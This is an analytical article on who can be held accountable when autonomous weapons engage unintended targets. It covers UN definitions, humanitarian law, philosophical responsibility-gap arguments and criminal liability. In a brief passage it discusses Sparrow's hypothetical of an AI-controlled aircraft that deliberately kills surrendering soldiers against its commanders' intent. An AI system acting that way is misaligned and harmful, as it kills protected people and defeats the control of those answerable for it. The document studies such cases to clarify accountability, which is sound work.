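# Accountability and decision traceability in autonomous weapon engagements

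## Autonomous weapons, unintended engagements and the people involved

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (uses force against) targets without a human carrying out those steps. Some are old and simple. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations observed in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?* that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. Ships have carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own since the 1970s. Newer weapons, mostly drones, search an area with a camera or other sensor and compare what it detects with a stored description of a target. The person who launches one may not know precisely which target it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

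Autonomous weapons sometimes hit things that nobody meant them to hit. Many people's decisions contribute to such a strike, from the officials who ordered the weapon to the operator who launched it. Whether any of them can fairly be held accountable for the result depends on what each of them decided and what they knew at the time.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The closest thing to an agreed international description of autonomous weapons comes from a UN body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a later meeting (transcript in United Nations, 2026). In substance, paragraph 25 covers any combination of weapons and technological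 components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The wording changed late, and on 3 September the chair was still warning delegates that the paragraph might change, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The version to quote is therefore the final report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, rather than the drafts that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists beside it.

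The chair called this a working characterization, and it is not binding. In November 2026 the treaty's member states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

Shortly before adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of the paragraph, and his remarks are recorded in a machine-generated United Nations transcript. Whether a system qualifies depends on what it is capable of doing, regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group considered tests based on function or purpose but did not adopt them. On this reading, a drone with one mode in which an operator confirms every target and another in which nobody does would seem to qualify, even if its crew only ever uses the first. For accountability, then, the mode the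 crew used on the day matters more than the weapon's category.

The chair's other clarification concerned people who narrow down the targets in advance. A commander might send the weapon against one particular column of vehicles, or she might tell it to look for any tank in a valley. In the second case, she sets only a class of targets, and the system determines which members to attack. The chair's reading keeps this second system inside the characterization. Under an earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon likewise stays in the category even if an operator sets the parameters of the target.

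Remotely piloted drones fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Software may help to steer such a drone or pick out objects on the screen, but a person chooses the target and fires. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* distinguishes both autonomous weapons and remotely piloted drones from AI-assisted systems, which may track targets or recommend an attack but leave the decision to fire to an operator. Software that recommends targets or actions to a person is usually called a decision-support system. Its image-recognition code may be identical to the code in an autonomous weapon, but a person must decide to act on its output before force is used.

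In principle, that decision means someone can always be held to account, but the pace of recommendations can make this doubtful. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy criticised the "very narrow" UN agenda for leaving out the use of AI to generate targets, in an AFP report carried by Arab News. He pointed to the 2026 war against Iran, in which he said American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day. An officer who approves targets at close to that rate may exercise little judgment over each one.

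### Unintended engagements

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition also includes damage to bystanders and their property beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when to fire) and the commander's intent allow. The department was revising the directive in 2026 and had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

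This test depends on what commanders and operators had in mind, regardless of what the designer had in mind. The directive's glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) cites that definition to show that any assessment the directive reserves to the operator is a human one.

An operator can intend to hit a target without having specified it. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a United States statement to the expert group, describes a way of using autonomous weapons in which the operator "has not expressly intended to strike a specific target or group of targets". Suppose an army launches a drone that hunts self-propelled guns, which are artillery pieces on tracks, and it destroys a gun that nobody knew was there. No one specified that gun, but it is the kind of target the crew meant to hit. The engagement would be unintended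 if the drone instead matched a combine harvester's bulk and long unloading pipe to the stored description of a gun and killed the driver.

Real cases are harder to classify as intended or unintended. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, operators directed the drone towards the station and onboard software then selected the specific target, probably some propane tanks. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators based this conclusion on the recovered wreckage, which contained a small Nvidia computer and what appeared to be visual-recognition software. The wreckage is decent evidence that software made the final selection, but it doesn't show what the Russian crew intended. If they meant to hit the station, the engagement was intended,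 even though none of them chose the specific target.

### The rules of attack and the lawful mistake

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, and A News identifies three of its rules as relevant to a decision to attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians or their property, though civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require people who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to check that the target is military and to spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that they were wrong.

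Words like "expects" and "feasible" tie these rules to what people knew, or should have known, at the time, so not every wrong hit is unlawful. In the harvester example, the driver's death may well be a lawful mistake if the planners had checked fresh imagery, had good grounds to believe that the farmers had left, and relied on tests in which the drone hardly ever confused farm machinery with guns. But if an intelligence officer had reported that the harvest was under way and nobody narrowed the search area, the death probably follows from a failure to take precautions, which is a breach. The burnt-out harvester looks the same in both cases, so an investigator can tell them apart only from evidence of what people knew and did.

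How well a machine must perform before a commander may rely on it remains unsettled. In *Agenda item 5(a)*, the United States suggested to the other states that it was worth exploring when a decision-maker may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective.

An engagement can be intended and still be unlawful. A crew that deliberately sends a drone into a crowded market, for example, commits a war crime.

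### From requirement to engagement

The decisions behind the harvester strike would have begun years earlier, when military staff and procurement officials wrote the requirement for a drone that finds self-propelled guns. At that point they could still change nearly everything. They could require an operator to confirm each target, require the drone to stop searching when it loses its radio link, or buy something else. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in a briefing note on the UNODA page, treats procurement as the phase when states specify how people and machines will interact.

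The manufacturer's engineers turn the requirement into a design. They choose the sensors, set how close a match must be before the drone attacks, and determine whether anyone can call it back. They also build in the conditions under which the system will apply force, which *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, calls the target profile. The engineers decide what the drone records about itself, too, which affects traceability, the practical ability to reconstruct afterwards what information the system and the people around it had, what they decided and what they did. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that negotiators removed references to traceability from the UN text, so the text does not encourage engineers to provide for it.

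Not all autonomous weapons use artificial intelligence, but where the software learns from examples, somebody has to choose and label the training data. Suppose the data team gathered thousands of pictures of guns and only a handful of farm machinery. Adding more pictures of harvesters during collection would have taken little extra work. After training, the engineers have to retrain and retest the software, because no single line of code controls how it identifies harvesters.

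Test engineers choose the terrain, weather and objects for the drone's trials. They usually cannot change the design, but they can find and record its errors and recommend limits on its use. Lawyers then examine whether the armed forces could use the weapon lawfully, though it is better to involve them much earlier. SIPRI notes that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires its parties to review new weapons in this way. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, told the expert group in September 2026 that each state conducts such reviews in accordance with its own obligations. A legal reviewer can advise against the weapon or propose conditions, such as a ban on using it over farmland in summer. Senior defence officials decide whether to approve it for service. They can reject it, send it back or restrict its use, and their decision applies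 to every later mission.

A commander and her staff plan the mission, with intelligence officers and usually a legal adviser. They choose where the drone searches for targets, for how long, and with which target profile, but they cannot change what it recognises. An earlier chair's summary, which appears in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, called on states to ensure that a commander or operator exercises judgement over these matters, through constraints on the weapon and the parameters of its use. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the expert group's 2023 report also includes limits on targets, duration and scope, along with training for operators.

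The operator activates the drone on the commander's order. Until then, he can check the settings, report that conditions have changed, and hold the launch. After that, no person chooses the target or decides to attack. The software finds a match and the drone dives. The operator can supervise if the designers gave him a video link and an abort command, and if jamming does not cut the link. He then has perhaps a few seconds between the match and the impact to notice that the software has mistaken a harvester for a gun. The commander can still ground any drones she has not yet launched.

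People later in this chain have less power to change the weapon but know more about the place where it will strike. The data team could have known that the software's training data included very few harvesters, and the intelligence officer that it was harvest week. Neither had any reason to know what the other knew unless someone wrote it down and passed it on. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a death can ever be no one's fault because the relevant knowledge was divided among so many people.

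### Six meanings of "responsible"

Part of that dispute comes from the word "responsible", because someone who asks who is responsible for the driver's death may be asking any of these questions.

| Kind of responsibility | What it asks | In the harvester case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whose acts, or what events, contributed to the harm? | The labeller who left out harvesters contributed, and so did the dust that blurred the camera's view. |
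| Moral blame | Did someone act wrongly, without a good excuse? | A test engineer saw the drone confuse harvesters with guns and kept it out of her report. |
| Criminal guilt | Did someone commit a crime, with the state of mind that the crime requires? | An operator recognised the harvester on his screen and deliberately let the attack run. |
| State responsibility | Did a state breach its obligations under international law? | The state whose army launched the drone owes reparation for a failure to take precautions. |
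| Civil liability | Does someone owe compensation under private law? | The driver's family sues the manufacturer over a defective recognition system. |
| Accountability | Who must explain their decisions to a body that can judge them and impose consequences? | The commander tells a board of inquiry why she sent the drone over farmland in harvest week, and the board can remove her from command. |

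The answers often differ. The labeller may have caused part of the harm while carefully following instructions, and no one would blame him for it. A state can owe reparation for a strike in which none of its soldiers committed a crime. The commander owes the board an explanation even if the board then finds that she did nothing wrong.

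## Testing the claim that no one can fairly be blamed

Some philosophers argue that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame. In outline, the argument has three steps:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The more a machine learns for itself or acts without people, the less anyone can control or foresee what it does.
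3. So some of the harms that such machines cause are nobody's fault.

Many cases fall outside the argument that no one can fairly be blamed. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate, Oimann (2023) sets aside the "easy cases", in which someone uses the weapon as a tool for a crime. In the hard cases, the weapon does harm although no person acted intentionally or carelessly. Even these are responsibility gaps only if someone ought to answer for the harm. A death by lightning, for example, leaves no such gap, because no one ought to answer for it.

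### Losing control through learning

The argument goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, applied it to machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He began with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer specifies how a device will behave and passes control to the user through the operating manual, so the user can predict what it will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

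Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that films the terrain, stores each image with an estimate of how hard the ground was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it collected on Mars.

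Matthias described programmers losing control in stages. They write every line of a conventional program, so they can find and correct a faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, and engineers can only probe it with test cases. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces their control further by removing the boundary between training and use. Engineers have to allow mistakes because the system learns by making them.

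Only some weapons fit this description. If engineers freeze a drone's software before its trials, it flies its missions with the weights they tested. It may still surprise them, but the trials are good evidence of how it will behave in similar conditions. If the army lets the software update itself in the field, the trials tested an earlier version of the weapon. Matthias, who had traffic control and medical diagnosis in mind, thought that society could not do without learning machines, but an army can decline to field a weapon that learns in use.

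In a footnote, Matthias also argued that statistical predictions are no use in settling responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. This seems to be a mistake. People rightly blame a driver who runs a red light and hits someone, even though he couldn't have predicted whom he would hit, or whether he would hit anyone. Blame requires that he could have foreseen the risk, and people often use statistics to foresee risks.

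### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He held that armies owe their enemies someone who can be held responsible for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person is and what their reasons were. In his view, isolated accidents don't breach this condition, but using a weapon is unethical if its nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a while, because combat is getting faster and enemies can jam the weapon's radio link.

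In Sparrow's test case, an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asked whom a court should try for this war crime, and he ruled out the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine.

He excused the programmers on two grounds. First, they may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. Second, a system that learns from experience can act in ways its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

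A warning moves responsibility to the people who field the weapon, so it doesn't create a gap. It also excuses only those who gave it, so the test engineer who kept the drone's harvester errors out of her report can't appeal to one. The comparison with parents is even weaker, because engineers have more control over a weapon than parents have over a child. Engineers can't predict a weapon's every output, but they can select every example it learns from, run thousands of trials before it is fielded, and restrict it to one valley for twenty minutes.

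Sparrow compared a commander's responsibility for autonomous weapons with an officer's responsibility for artillery. Shells may land off target, and the officer who orders the gunners to fire accepts that risk and remains responsible for the deaths. Sparrow granted that existing autonomous weapons resemble artillery in this respect. He thought the comparison would fail for more autonomous weapons because they would really choose their own targets, and the officer's orders would influence their actions without determining them. But he conceded that the sense in which such a machine "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious".

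So the commander escapes blame only if the machine has something like a will. The drone that killed the harvester driver ran image-matching software and had nothing like a will, and the commander had decided to send it over farmland. Her only possible excuse is that nobody told her about the flaw.

Sparrow argued that the machine cannot be held responsible because blame makes sense only for something that people could punish, and punishment requires real suffering. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses this as the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. For any weapon now foreseeable, ruling out the machine is the most secure of Sparrow's eliminations, but it makes the commander harder to excuse. If a weapon has no ends of its own, it is hard to see how it could relieve her of responsibility any more than an artillery shell does.

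Sparrow answered that something can be autonomous enough to escape its commander's control without being responsible for what it does. He compared such machines to child soldiers, and said that when child armies kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. That is hard to accept, because the adult who armed the children and sent them to fight is plainly to blame. He is at fault for deciding to use them, and his blame extends to the killing that anyone could have expected.

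### Is fielding the weapon the fault?

The most direct reply to the claim that no one can fairly be blamed is that if nobody can predict what a weapon will do, fielding it is reckless, and the people who fielded it are to blame for the results.

Suppose trials show that the drone attacks the wrong object once in 2,000 launches, and the army plans 4,000 launches in similar conditions. Its officials should expect about two wrong strikes, and the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent. They can foresee that somebody may well be in danger without knowing who it will be.

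Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, agree that using an opaque system may be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability will be dangerous. But they point out that the users may not know what mistakes it could make, or why, and so can't limit its use to prevent them. Nobody can stop the weapon either if it is beyond radio range. A commander who knows that her drone confuses harvesters with guns can keep it away from farms, but if nobody suspects the confusion, she hasn't wrongly left out any particular precaution.

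The testers may still be at fault. Before a war in farming country, they should have included farm machinery in the drone's trials. But testing has to stop at some point, and there will be a few errors that no reasonable programme would have found.

A defender of Sparrow can also object that this reply finds too little blame for the massacre. An official who accepted a small risk that an aircraft would massacre prisoners did something bad, but much less bad than massacring prisoners, and no one is left to answer for the massacre itself. Criminal law has the same problem, because it usually requires intent or something close to it. The objection has force in Sparrow's example but much less in the harvester case, where the drone had no motives. That strike was a mistake rather than a murder, so carelessness is the right thing to look for.

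### Deaths within a tolerated failure rate

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some deaths will be nobody's fault but deny that autonomous weapons make this a new problem. Oimann describes their comparison with a bridge. Engineers design it to an agreed level of reliability, contractors have to meet that level, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses in conditions it was supposed to withstand, at least one person is responsible. If a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, and building for such storms would have been very expensive, perhaps no one is.

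On this view, the officials who approve a weapon should set a reliability level and make sure the weapon meets it. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp took a similar position in 2023, arguing that harms from autonomous machines are either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, so there is no responsibility gap. They say people should worry instead about a "control gap", which exists when a machine's risks exceed what is morally acceptable. This focus on risk is useful to anyone who has to approve a weapon, because they can estimate risk before the first launch instead of assigning blame after a death.

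The bridge comparison is misleading about who bears the risk. People who cross a bridge benefit from it and have at least some say, through their governments, in how safe it should be. A farmer whose valley a hostile army is searching has neither. He may have no reason to accept a failure rate that suits the army, so whoever sets that rate owes a justification that takes him into account.

A measured error rate also holds only for conditions like those of the trials. A drone that makes one error in 2,000 launches over desert might make one in 50 over wheat fields in harvest week. An army that wants to call a death a tolerated failure therefore has to show that it used the weapon only in the conditions it had tested.

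Even then, someone has to decide that the risk is acceptable, and the driver's family can reasonably ask who made that decision and on what evidence.

### Responsibility that comes with command

Other replies appeal to command or supervision. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The commander can't steer the drone once it is searching, but if she doesn't launch it, it kills nobody. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* also answers Sparrow by placing the weapon within the military chain of command. Oimann reports that Sven Nyholm compares a military robot to a child gardening under a parent's supervision. The child does the work, but the parent started it and oversees it.

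The best objection concerns what the commander knows. Oimann points out that a commander trains her human subordinates, whereas people elsewhere largely determine how an autonomous weapon behaves. It would be unfair to hold her responsible merely because of her position, and it is hard to say how much she should have known. Armies can partly resolve that difficulty by specifying what a commander must understand before she launches and who must tell her. If she then launches without that knowledge, either she or the person who should have informed her has failed.

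Someone could agree in advance to be responsible for a weapon that they can't fully predict. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call this a "moral gambit", and Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose something similar, a "blank check" that an informed officer signs. This answers the complaint that armies would be imposing responsibility on people who never accepted it, at least if officers are free to refuse. They may not be free to refuse if promotion depends on signing.

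More fundamentally, consent can't make someone guilty. If a colonel signs for the drone and it kills through an error that no one could have discovered, she has promised to bear the consequences but has done nothing wrong. Oimann groups such proposals with compensation schemes, which can settle who pays but can't make anyone deserve punishment. A signature can still commit the colonel to explaining the strike, and if the army makes her read the test results before signing, it is also evidence of what she knew.

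Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can include new kinds of entities. In a passage that Oimann quotes, he suggests that people could sanction a machine by restricting what it may do or rewriting its code. Engineers should do both after a wrong strike, but these measures only repair the machine and leave the driver's family with nobody to question.

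Tigard's claim that people can adapt their practices of blame to new circumstances is more convincing, but they may adapt them badly. John Danaher, whose work Oimann also discusses, argues that people look for someone to punish after a serious harm, and that robots will leave them without a suitable candidate. People may then settle for an unsuitable one, and the operator who pressed the launch button is the easiest to find.

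These replies leave only a narrow set of cases that might still be true responsibility gaps. In these cases, no reasonable test would have revealed the error, the weapon met a defensible standard of reliability, and its users stayed within the tested conditions and knew what they ought to have known. Some philosophers would call a death in such a case an accident. Either way, an army that says no one was at fault should have to produce evidence for each of these points.

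### Four gaps, and what records could do about them

Blame is one of several kinds of responsibility that can be lacking after a strike. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps, and better records would help with some of them much more than others.

Matthias and Sparrow had in mind the culpability gap, in which no one deserves blame for the harm. Records can't close a genuine culpability gap, because a document can't make an innocent person guilty. But they can expose a false gap. If the armed forces store the raw trial results where the test engineer can't alter them, investigators will find the harvester errors that she left out of her report.

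A moral accountability gap exists when people can't understand their own part in what happened or explain it to others because a machine came between their intentions and the result. An operator who can say only that the system found a match is in this position. Records narrow the gap if they preserve what he saw and why he let the attack continue. A log of the software's outputs is not enough. As Oimann argues against purely technical solutions, tracing every cause of a strike shows who contributed to it but not whether any of them is morally responsible.

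The public accountability gap concerns citizens who can't get an explanation from the officials who act in their name. Records help more directly with this gap than with the others, but even a complete log helps only if a court, parliament or board of inquiry can obtain it and has someone who understands it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remaining gap, in active responsibility, arises before a weapon is launched. The people who design or use a system may not know what they are supposed to do to prevent harm, or may lack the means or motivation to do it. The main remedy is training and clearly assigned duties. Record-keeping can help a little if it happens early enough, because a planner who has to write down whether farmers are in the fields is more likely to check.

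### Many hands

In the harvester case, a labeller, a test engineer, an intelligence officer and a commander might each have contributed to the driver's death. The problem of many hands is how to allocate responsibility when a harm has many contributors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that complexity makes this harder in any technology. People can easily mistake the resulting confusion for a responsibility gap.

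Oimann distinguishes the problem of many hands from a responsibility gap, because in a case of many hands there is still a responsible party, even if it is only the group. Adding contributors doesn't leave each with less responsibility, since responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. For example, two guards who drown a prisoner together are each fully to blame. Where the contributions are small, Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer say it is appropriate to hold many people to account, each to a small degree.

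Blame is difficult to assign when everybody did their own job acceptably. Suppose the data team recorded its shortage of harvester pictures and the intelligence officer recorded the harvest, but neither had any reason to tell the other. An investigator could then know exactly who contributed what and still not know how to distribute the blame. The army failed as an organisation, because it had given nobody the job of putting the two facts together. Often, though, an official designed the approval procedure, and the investigator should ask why it didn't include a step for doing this before concluding that only the institution was at fault.

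To distinguish a problem of many hands from a true responsibility gap, an investigator has to ask what each contributor knew or should have known, and whether they fell short. If several people fell a little short, they share responsibility and the investigator has to allocate it among them. A true gap exists only if nobody fell short and the procedure connecting the contributors was also reasonable.

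### The 2026 impossibility result

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, claim to prove that beyond a certain level of machine autonomy no satisfactory way of assigning responsibility to individuals exists. Their theorem concerns "human-agent collectives", in which people and AI systems act together and influence one another. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a set of shares and impose four conditions:

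- **Attributability:** only those whose actions changed the probability of the outcome receive a share.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability that they could have assigned to that type of outcome, given what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is larger than some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The proof requires a loop in which people and machines respond to one another. For each machine in a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply its executive autonomy, the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, by its epistemic autonomy, a measure of how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the lowest product is Λ. They argue that for certain outcomes no member of the loop has foresight greater than 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares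 can total at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

With one operator and one drone, the threshold is 0.5. If Λ is 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3, which leaves 0.4 of the responsibility with no one. On this account, audit trails can't recover the missing share because they don't change what anyone could foresee. Tools that make the machine more predictable to its supervisor can recover it, but they do so by lowering Λ.

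Besides the loop, the theorem assumes that each machine follows a mixture of a human-aligned policy and a policy of its own, although a weaker condition on information is also enough. It also assumes that the feedback settles into a single equilibrium, and that an agent can foresee an outcome if and only if it can affect that outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran their calculations on 3,000 randomly generated collectives, and they say this checks the model's consistency but doesn't show that it fits real systems.

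Many weapons under military command fall outside the theorem because they involve no loop. When an operator launches a drone that he can't recall, influence runs one way, from commander to operator to drone, and Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that one-way arrangements always allow a satisfactory assignment. Adding a video link and an abort command creates a loop with two members. The drone would then cross the threshold of 0.5 only if, more than half the time, it acted in ways its operator would not approve, and the people who fielded such a drone would be to blame for fielding it. But the paper also uses "executive autonomy" to mean how much the machine's own policy determines its behaviour, whether or not the results are acceptable. By that definition, a fully autonomous drone could score much higher.

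The remaining assumptions fit combat poorly. An attack that lasts a few seconds has little time to reach equilibrium. An officer who watches the video but has no abort command can foresee the strike but not stop it. The assumptions more plausibly fit a swarm that adapts to a commander's orders over several hours while she adapts her orders to its reports.

The conditions are open to objection whatever the weapon. The completeness condition treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, which Oimann denies. A commander can be fully responsible for an order without reducing the operator's responsibility. The foreseeability condition also has odd results. If a sniper deliberately shoots at a civilian with a 30 per cent chance of hitting, and the civilian dies, the sniper could bear at most 30 per cent of the responsibility for the death. By completeness, someone else would have to bear the rest.

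The bound on foresight is also doubtful. Anyone who sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market can foresee that civilians will die, even if they cannot predict whom it will kill. The derivation in the appendix includes a term for how probable the outcome was in the first place, but the final bound omits it.

Falling below the threshold also does not show that people can carry all the responsibility, because Tibebu and Shemtaga allow machines to hold shares of it. They acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. State responsibility already works roughly this way.

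Their point about audit trails is sound for a single strike, since a log made during an attack can't improve the foresight of people who have already launched, though it can help the next crew. Once the army has learned from a log that the drone mistook a harvester for a gun, and has passed this on, a commander who sends the same drone over the same fields can no longer say that nobody could have known.

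## What courts and claims can reach

A person can deserve blame for a wrong strike even when no court can convict them or make them pay damages. Bo (2025) reported in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system. Lawyers therefore have to predict how judges would rule, mostly from cases about shells, helicopters and human subordinates.

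### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. It is also a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

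Knowing that a consequence might occur does not satisfy Article 30 of the Rome Statute. Someone who sees that civilians may die and goes ahead anyway is reckless. Many European legal systems have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, in which the person foresees the harm as possible and accepts it. The ICC declined to extend Article 30 to *dolus eventualis* in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025).

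Additional Protocol I sets a different test. Under Article 85, an attack on civilians is a grave breach if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. States must prosecute those suspected of grave breaches or hand them over for prosecution. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, "wilfully" includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this interpretation when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. The ICC must apply its own statute, but a national court may be able to use the protocol's standard if its country has written it into domestic law.

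Suppose trials over wheat fields showed that the drone attacks the wrong object once in 50 launches. A commander who has read the results launches one drone over farmland in harvest week, and it kills a harvester driver. Article 30 rules out a conviction because knowing of a 2 per cent risk falls far short of knowing that a driver would die. Under the "wilful" standard, the prosecutor could argue for one, especially if the commander could easily have waited a week.

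If she launches 200 drones that week, she should expect about four wrong hits, and the chance of none is less than 2 per cent, so she is practically certain that some will occur. That still may not be enough for the ICC to convict her, because the crime is directing an attack against civilians and she was attacking guns. But war crimes judges have sometimes inferred from an indiscriminate attack that civilians were its real target. The prosecutor could also charge her with knowingly causing excessive harm, which would depend largely on how valuable the guns were.

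The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an earlier article by Bo, from 2021, that dealt with recklessness. She argued that interpreting the crime of attacking civilians to include recklessness would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians. But she found that most cases where people and machines select targets together would not meet even this lower standard. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and autonomy changes what the people involved are aware of. For example, an operator whose drone has a good record may never think about harvesters.

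*War Torts* (Crootof 2016) reaches much the same conclusion. If an autonomous weapon is treated as just another weapon, the person who deploys it is liable only if she intended civilian harm or used the weapon despite foreseeing that such harm was reasonably likely. So accepting recklessness as grounds for conviction would help prosecutors if they could prove that a commander read the trial report and ignored it, but not if she never received it.

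### The operator, the commander and the designer

The operator is the easiest to convict if he recognises the harvester on his screen and deliberately lets the drone continue, because he then knows that a civilian will die. But he does nothing at that moment, and criminal law is more reluctant to punish people for failing to act.

*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, explains why the choice of treaty matters. Liability for a crime by omission seems to be limited to crimes defined by their result. Additional Protocol I defines the crime of attacking civilians partly by its result, death or serious injury. The Rome Statute defines the corresponding crime by the conduct of directing the attack, whether or not anyone is hurt. An operator who decides not to press the abort button might therefore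 be guilty in a national court that follows the protocol but not at the ICC. Even in the national court, the prosecutor would have to show that the legal system treats omissions like acts and that the operator had a duty to intervene.

A prosecutor at the ICC could reply that launching a drone and supervising it are parts of one attack, which continues until impact. That seems sensible, since an operator is hardly a bystander to a weapon he launched. But the argument is harder to make if the operator launched the drone in good faith and formed his intent only when the harvester appeared.

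Bo has also written about the failure to stop an attack. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes her example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians. Bo expects omissions to become more important as people's role in targeting shrinks to supervision. But if an army gives its operators four seconds to recognise a mistake, most will miss it without committing any crime.

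A commander who orders the launch has clearly acted, but Bo reports that the lawyer Paola Gaeta has raised doubts about whether an attack caused by an AI failure counts as the act of the commander or user. These doubts are weak if the drone attacks the wrong object inside the area the commander assigned to it, because she ordered an attack there, just as she might have ordered artillery fire. They are more serious if the drone leaves that area and hits a village 30 kilometres away. In most cases, the commander's state of mind will be harder to prove than that the attack was her act.

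Designers are the hardest to convict. A designer who secretly programs a drone to attack school buses has the required intent, and a court could treat the crew as his unwitting instrument. A careless designer lacks that intent, and he may have finished his work years before the war for a customer he never met. The Rome Statute also punishes people who assist a crime, but in general they must do so for the purpose of facilitating it. There must also be a crime, and the crew in the harvester case committed none.

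Even the test engineer who hid the drone's harvester errors probably isn't a war criminal. She wanted her report to look good and may have hoped the errors would never matter. Prosecutors would also have to connect her omission to a death in another country years later. Bo expects courts to ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, but notes that some AI methods are so opaque that the question may be impossible to answer. Here the engineer's own records would make it much easier to answer, because she had seen the same error.

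Charges for ordinary offences may be more useful than war crimes charges. A national prosecutor could charge the engineer with falsifying a report and, in some countries, with manslaughter. In the US armed forces, a service member can be guilty of dereliction of duty through neglect alone. These charges lack the stigma of a war crime, but they better fit what she did.

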